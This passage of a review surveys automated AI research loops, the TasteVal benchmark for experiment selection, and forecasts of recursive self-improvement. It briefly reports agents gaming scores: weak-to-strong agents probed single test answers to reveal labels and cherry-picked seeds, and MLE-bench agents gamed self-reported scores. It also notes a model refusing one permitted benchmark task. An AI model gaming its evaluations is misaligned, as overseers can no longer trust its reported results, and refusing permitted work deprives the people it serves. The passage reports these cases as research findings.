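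A test on an unfamiliar model family is encouraging, though it covers only 12 situations from two tasks. The team removed every Qwen3 record from training and from the predictor's prompt, and LM2LM still gained 53.72 on Qwen3 models. GPT-6 Sol, given records from the other families, gained 21.63.

The largest model in the evaluation had 486 million parameters. Every proposal was a single set of changes to a reference recipe, and the proposers had to use settings from a prepared library, although they could choose new values and combinations. Lin and colleagues did not test whether LM2LM can carry out a long project in which each improvement builds on the last.

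### Running every idea

A loop that tests every idea by running it avoids the predictor's errors. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a loop for two problems: training a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, and improving GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, for teaching mathematics to a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

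A language model writes ideas in plain English. A program then has a model write ten versions of the code change needed to test each idea in parallel, allows up to two repairs of each version, and keeps the first one that fits the existing code. Another program finds free GPUs, runs the experiment and returns the score. With two Claude 4.5 models, over 90% of the pretraining ideas produced a result.

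The team first used these results in an evolutionary search. In each round, the model wrote some ideas by combining earlier ones that had beaten the baseline, and it was told to make the rest different from earlier ideas. Half the ideas were combinations at first, and that share grew over later rounds. With 240 pretraining ideas, this search found better ones than sampling the same number without feedback.

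| | Mathematics accuracy | Pretraining time to the target loss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best result of the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human mathematics result comes from a Stanford course in which students had the same assignment. The search led by 0.6 points, which means little because it picked its winner from hundreds of ideas scored on the same validation questions. In pretraining, the human record was more than nine times as fast as the search's best result. That record came from a public contest with many contributors, while the search ran for ten rounds. Two of the three models stopped improving early. All three date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

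Si and colleagues then used the real scores as rewards for reinforcement learning. This improved the average idea but not the best one, because the model settled on a few ideas that were easy to implement. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports batches of 128 pretraining ideas on 1,024 GPUs, or about 430 GPU-hours per batch at 25 minutes a run. The reward was 1 divided by the validation loss, or 0 if the code failed.

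That reward helps explain the result. The baseline loss of 3.255 earns 0.307, and the best loss the search found, 3.141, earns 0.318. Turning a failed run into an ordinary one therefore raises the reward about 27 times as much as turning an ordinary run into the best one, so a model trained this way learns mainly to avoid failures. LM2LM measures gains relative to seed noise, which makes good ideas stand out more, and adds its bonus for variety. On next-token models, the average score of the best of four proposals rose from 11.39 for the untrained proposer to 23.40 after training. The two projects differ in too many ways to show which part of the reward explains their different results.

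### A search can wear out its own score

Scores from real runs become less trustworthy when a research loop uses them repeatedly. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes this problem for an agent that trains a model, checks it on a validation set, and uses the result to decide what to try next. After many rounds, the top-scoring model may suit those validation examples without being better on new data.

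With 1,000 validation examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the choice of examples gives each measured accuracy a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If an agent tries 100 equally good models with independent errors, the highest-scoring one will look about 3 points better than it is. Real models tend to fail on the same examples, which reduces this overestimate, but an agent that adapts to each score can increase it. New training seeds don't remove it, because the validation examples stay the same.

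The effect is large on MLE-bench, a benchmark that gives agents past Kaggle competitions and awards medals based on the human leaderboard. In 2025, Toledo and colleagues let search agents explore as usual but chose the final submission by its hidden test score instead of its validation score. According to *AIRA_2* (2026), this raised the share of competitions in which the agents won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. The agents had found better programs but failed to pick them. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap partly to agents gaming their self-reported scores and partly to using one validation set for both the search and the final choice.

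A chess program has no such gap, because the rules that score its training games also score its matches.

*AIRA_2* also points out that when each run takes hours, an agent that does one run at a time gets too few results for tree search to be useful. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents and found that a simple agent that always builds on its best result so far nearly matched the best tree-search agent. The simple method tended to do better when improvements were plentiful, while broader searches tended to do better when they were rare. This supports the suggestion that research needs less deep lookahead than chess does, at least while easy improvements remain.

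### The "AlphaGo moment" claim

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), first titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, compared its results directly with AlphaGo. The researchers had language models design new forms of linear attention, a family of alternatives to the Transformer's attention mechanism that need less computation on long texts. Their system, ASI-Arch, proposes a design, writes the code, trains the model, analyses the result and stores the lessons for the next attempt.

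It ran 1,773 experiments on models of 20 million parameters, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or 5.6 per experiment. Of the designs tested, 1,350 beat DeltaNet, the human-designed baseline. The team tested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters, called 105 state of the art, and then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best of the five averaged 0.97 percentage points above DeltaNet over 14 benchmarks, compared with 0.34 points for Mamba2, a strong human design.

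The benchmark scores give reasons for caution. The best design led DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the eight benchmarks that had also guided the search, but by only 0.25 on the six new ones. In the same comparison, Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original, mostly because it did 6.6 points worse on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Small models also predicted BoolQ results poorly in DataDecide. One unreliable benchmark can therefore move the average by about half the size of the claimed gain.

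Xu and colleagues also report that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and conclude that more computation reliably brings more discoveries. But they counted designs that beat a fixed standard, so the count would keep rising even if the hundredth design were no better than the first. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which reports the same 1,773 rounds, describes the 105 designs more plainly as ones that surpassed DeltaNet.

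The comparison with AlphaGo is also weak because AlphaGo's self-play changed the weights of the networks that chose its moves, whereas ASI-Arch's language models stayed the same and only their notes grew. A language model classified half of the ideas in ASI-Arch's designs as coming from a library of about 100 human papers. ASI-Arch's results do show that a loop can run more than a thousand training experiments without supervision and find designs that keep a small advantage at 65 times the original size.

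Later work needed far fewer experiments. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that a search with 63 candidate evaluations produced a design that remained effective at about 1.3 billion parameters when compared with three more recent human designs.

### Measuring how well a system chooses experiments

Performance in these loops depends on both choosing experiments well and coding them well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two skills. The model under test acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments and interprets results but cannot write experiment code. A fixed Coder, Claude Opus 4.8, implements each experiment on one H100 and reports back. The Researcher sees its validation score but not the test score on which it is judged.

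The benchmark has eight unpublished tasks, including selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning models and modelling human preferences. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of GPU time and 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same Coder and limits but without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six attempts per task.

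The main measure is the compute multiplier:

$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU-hours the expert needed}}{\text{GPU-hours the model needed}}$$

Both numbers are measured at the same score, the lower of the two final scores. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reaches that score in 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn take geometric means over attempts and then over tasks. For models far from the human level, they compare each with a reference model of similar age and convert the result into human units.

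A separate performance multiplier compares final scores regardless of the time taken. On its scale, a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best human result scores 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier | Experiments proposed per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
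| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22 |
| Best human attempt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' GPU time to reach the same scores, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt, but its final results were only 14% better. The intervals are wide because the multipliers on individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. Recent models have evidently become much faster at reaching a good solution, while the quality of that solution has improved more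 slowly.

More thinking can replace some experiments. At low, medium and maximum reasoning effort, Opus 5.0 had multipliers of 0.58, 0.97 and 1.29. Another version had to keep reasoning between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current run had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result and decided in advance when to abandon a run. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version at maximum effort, but the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

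### Noise, novelty and hidden scores

The best human researchers handled noise more carefully than the models did. In the strongest human attempts among the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, researchers first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later discarded single-run improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. It still beat the human baseline on average, perhaps because the tasks are scored quickly and with little noise. Skipping repeat runs would do more harm where gains are close in size to the seed noise.

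Jaffe and Sherburn found no inventions in the models' solutions when they had a language model classify 540 final submissions by whether they tuned a known recipe, combined known parts, modified a part or invented one. The language model also found none among about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts, or among the human submissions, of which 20% tuned, 72% combined and 8% modified. A limit of 40 GPU-hours may leave too little time to develop something new, so the test is weak evidence about whether models could invent with more compute.

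TasteVal also includes a prediction test with 1,173 experiments from four tasks. A model reads the description of an experiment and the earlier results from the same attempt, then forecasts the validation score $y$. If $\hat{y}$ is the forecast and $D$ is the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the attempt, the error is

$$\min\left(\frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{D},\ 2\right)$$

Repeating the latest score as the forecast gives an average error of 0.608. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 of the experiments nine times each with new seeds and calculated that a perfect forecaster would still have an error of 0.211. The best models' errors are about halfway between these two figures. The true limit is probably higher than 0.211 because the repeats don't include differences in how the Coder might implement a description, so the best models may be slightly closer to the limit than halfway.

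Forecast errors have fallen by only about 0.05 a year, so the much faster rise in the compute multiplier must also have other causes, such as better choices about what to try after each result.

All of these results depend on a clear score. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the validation set and the scoring code and told the Researcher only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison with human experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the score. Both models tried to build their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden set. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly.

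### Research with and without a clear score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose a research problem with an exact score. The task is to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model with true labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

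Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23 on a set of chat preferences. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000. Each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. The agents did better when each began with a different research direction. Otherwise they soon converged on a few methods, much like the model that Si and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning.

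The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this. One trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. Others changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. This is easy when the score is exact, because any change must come from that one answer. TasteVal prevents this by hiding the test score.

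Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore tried two of the discovered methods on new data. The best one worked on both mathematics and coding problems, while the other worked only on mathematics. They applied a third method, which had scored 0.78, to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted the method poorly, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to depend on the models and data used to find them.

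Open-ended research has no such score. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that chooses a question, runs experiments and writes a paper. The team selected the most promising outputs at each stage and submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. One scored high enough for acceptance at the workshop, which took 70% of submissions. The team judged that none would have met the standard of the main conference. The papers went to review in 2025, so they are weak evidence of what the models in TasteVal could do.

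The team built an automated reviewer to compare many papers without human reviewers. On conference papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66%. Human reviewers had scored the same in an earlier study of how often they agree with one another. The automated reviewer also recommended about half of the papers that the conference had rejected. A loop that used its verdicts as rewards could learn to write papers that the reviewer overrates, as LM2LM's proposer did with fixed records. Correcting the reviewer would take new judgements from human experts, who are slow and often disagree, whereas Lin and colleagues could correct their predictor with 100 more training runs.

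## What researchers and forecasting models make of the difference

Forecasts of how fast AI would improve if AI systems took over researchers' work depend on whether the extra labour could make up for a shortage of chips through better-chosen or smaller experiments.

### What laboratory researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. In this scenario, research labour would rise 900-fold while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate. Most said the main constraint would be how long experiments take to run.

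| Researcher | Speed-up from better-designed experiments | Speed-up from smaller experiments | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% | 10 years' worth in 4 or 5 |
| 2 | Less than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) | More than from removing all bugs | 5 years' worth in 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 to 4 times | 10 times | 60 years' worth in 3 |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times | "massively speeds things up" | 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 |
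| 5 | 10–15% | 15–20% | 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 |

The two middle columns cover only the experimental part of a project. Some of the guesses don't fit together well. For example, Researcher 5 expects small gains from every source on the interviewers' list, which multiply to about 1.5, but also expects progress to be at least five times as fast over ten years.

One interviewee argued that many people already choose experiments well, that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get, and that past experiments offer little guidance. The last point looks weaker now, since Wang and colleagues found that records of past experiments greatly improved a language model's predictions, at least for small models. Another interviewee thought a few experiments probably account for most of the value. If a fifth of experiments produced four-fifths of the value, a researcher who could identify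 them in advance would get four times as much value per GPU-hour.

One researcher warned that smaller experiments may miss methods that work only at scale. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

Five people are a very small sample, and Forethought notes that they came from the interviewers' professional networks and probably represent researchers who expect fast progress.

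Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI. Six said that planning and forming hypotheses take little time but matter a great deal to a project. Three thought a shortage of compute could hold back automation, because AI agents would compete with experiments for the same chips. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Two years later, the best models in TasteVal chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, so both sets of interviews may underestimate what AI systems can contribute.

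### Where the skill comes from

People learn to choose good experiments largely by running experiments and seeing which ones taught them something. The skill is also specific to a field, and it soon goes out of date if the field changes quickly. An AI system that reasons better than any person would still need results to learn from, so its skill might not improve much without more experiments.

Much of what experts know is not written down, companies keep many records private, and people usually learn more by doing research than by reading about it. This may limit how much the system could learn from existing results, such as laboratory notes, experiment logs and interviews with experts.

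The LM2LM experiments support a middle position. The system's predictor failed with only old records, but 100 new runs were enough to keep it useful. Because the proposals drew on a prepared library of changes, a system exploring unfamiliar ideas might need many more runs.

### Selection skill as a multiplier

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a forecasting model centered on research taste, which it defines as skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. In the model, research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which a project can run experiments, so doubling taste has the same effect as doubling that rate.

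Let $S$ be software efficiency, meaning how far a developer can make a given amount of training compute go. If $T$ is taste and $X$ is the rate of experiments, the model's growth equation is

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} \propto S^{-\beta}\,T X$$

The left side is the proportional growth rate of $S$, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Better software also produces AI systems with better taste. If each doubling of $S$ brings $m$ doublings of taste, then $T$ is proportional to $S^m$. With compute and the rate of experiments fixed, the growth rate is therefore proportional to

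$$S^{\,m-\beta}$$

If $m$ is larger than $\beta$, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity, because improvements in taste are enough to keep progress accelerating without more compute or better coding. With $m = 0.5$, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last if $\beta = 0.4$, and about 7% more if $\beta = 0.6$.

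The equation assumes that taste can make up for any shortage of experiments and that research is equally dependent on compute throughout. AI Futures Project says that a shift towards research that needs less compute could speed up progress, but the model leaves this out. Other models leave out shortages of experimental compute altogether. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, explicitly sets them aside and examines when AI labour can replace human labour.

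### Do experiments have to grow with the frontier?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace compute in AI research. More labour might make up for less compute by allowing researchers to design experiments more carefully, select them better and test ideas at small scale first. The argument against this is that researchers eventually have to test ideas in large, expensive runs.

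They combine research compute $K$ and labour $L$ into research effort $F$. With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, their formula is

$$F = \left(\tfrac12 K^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The next table shows how Forethought's 900-fold increase in labour would change research effort if compute stayed fixed.

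| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Research effort with 900 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 300 times | None |
| 1 | 30 times | None |
| 0.89 | 15 times | 325 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No increase | No increase |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, $\sigma$, is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits research effort, and Whitfill and Wu consider runaway progress from software alone implausible. But if $\sigma$ is only slightly below 1, the limit can be high enough to allow a large temporary acceleration. The interviewees' guesses of 2 to 20 times faster progress would correspond to elasticities between 0.5 and about 0.93 if progress were proportional to effort.

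To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their ratio of compute to staff between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their first estimate was 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute.

Their second estimate assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

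$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

Here $x$ is the benefit of learning from smaller runs. If researchers can extrapolate accurately from experiments that use a thousandth of the frontier's compute, $x$ is 1,000. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour would be useless without more near-frontier experiments.

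The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it to a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. With $x$ constant, this also makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. That would make experimental compute nine times as large as training compute, though the two sources may not separate the categories in the same way.

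The first estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different calculation. This moves the elasticity below 1, the value that separates their two conclusions, though they describe the results as qualitatively similar. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive.

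Even a large $x$ would not prevent the shortage if it stayed constant. If the compute for frontier training grew tenfold and research compute stayed the same, a company could run only a tenth as many near-frontier experiments, unless $x$ also grew tenfold. Experiments would have to keep shrinking relative to the frontier. Studies of proxy runs show that $x$ can be large when researchers choose training data, but they do not show whether it grows as frontier models do. The Transformer's advantage increased with scale, which is a reason to doubt that $x$ grows this way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also treats the question as open, because small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales.

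### Whether the feedback loop is strong enough yet

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in compute or human labour. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score for general ability. Its condition is

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gain per ECI point} \times 6.5 > 1$$

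The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper estimates that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The 6.5 comes from data on how capability rises with training compute, and means that a 10% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.65 ECI points. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a one-point improvement in AI systems raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

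The paper's rough estimate is 9%, based on how much engineers say AI speeds up their work. A one-point improvement would then lead to research that adds about 0.6 points, then another 0.35, and so on, until the total levels off at about 2.4 points. At 15%, each point would produce another full point.

Both numbers are uncertain. Engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them, and the paper says the gain per point has been rising. The threshold depends on the return to research, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for a closely related measure. A return of 1.9 instead of 1 would lower the threshold to about 8%, below the current estimate of 9%. A shortage of experimental compute would work in the other direction, by reducing how much each improvement in AI helps research.

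### TasteVal's trend in the forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn measured how quickly AI systems improve at choosing experiments and put their result into both models. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

The analysis using the AI Futures Model started from the settings that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, used in August 2026, in which taste doubles about every 8 ECI points. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Across 10,000 simulations, replacing 8 with 4.6 changed the results as follows.

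| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The extrapolations assume that the recent trend continues and that skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve equally fast. The trend is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original value of 8. Before GPT-5.2, each doubling took 15.7 points.

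In the other model, a doubling every 4.6 points means that each ECI point makes experimental compute about 15% more productive, since $\ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151$. If $S_E$ is the share of research spending that goes to experiments and $S_K$ the share that goes to running AI researchers, the condition becomes roughly

$$0.151\,S_E + \gamma S_K > 0.154$$

Here $\gamma$ is the gain in an AI researcher's work per ECI point, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts between 0.15 and 0.3. In a fully automated laboratory, where the two shares add up to 1, a $\gamma$ above about 0.21 is enough for progress to sustain itself under almost any split of spending. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, progress can sustain itself only when $\gamma$ is in the upper half of its range and experiments take less than about 30% of spending. If experiments take half, the left side reaches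 only about 0.126 even when $\gamma$ is 0.3. Choosing experiments better therefore strengthens the loop considerably, but it may not be enough while a large share of the budget still goes to human researchers.

Both calculations also assume that the rate of improvement on TasteVal carries over to frontier research. The assumption would still hold if AI systems were worse at choosing frontier experiments than TasteVal experiments, as long as they improved by the same percentage with each ECI point. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, the multipliers of an older and a newer model fell by similar proportions, so they found no sign that progress is slower on less clearly defined problems. This gives the assumption some support, but the comparison covers only two models and four tasks.

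The tasks still differ from frontier research in ways that matter for the rate of improvement. Their scores contain little noise, so TasteVal shows little about how quickly models are getting better at handling gains close in size to the seed noise. The small compute budget also makes it hard to test whether a model can tell which small-scale gains will last in a much larger run. On the other hand, Jaffe and Sherburn measured only experiments run one after another, and they think models are probably improving faster at using many chips at once, as frontier laboratories do.
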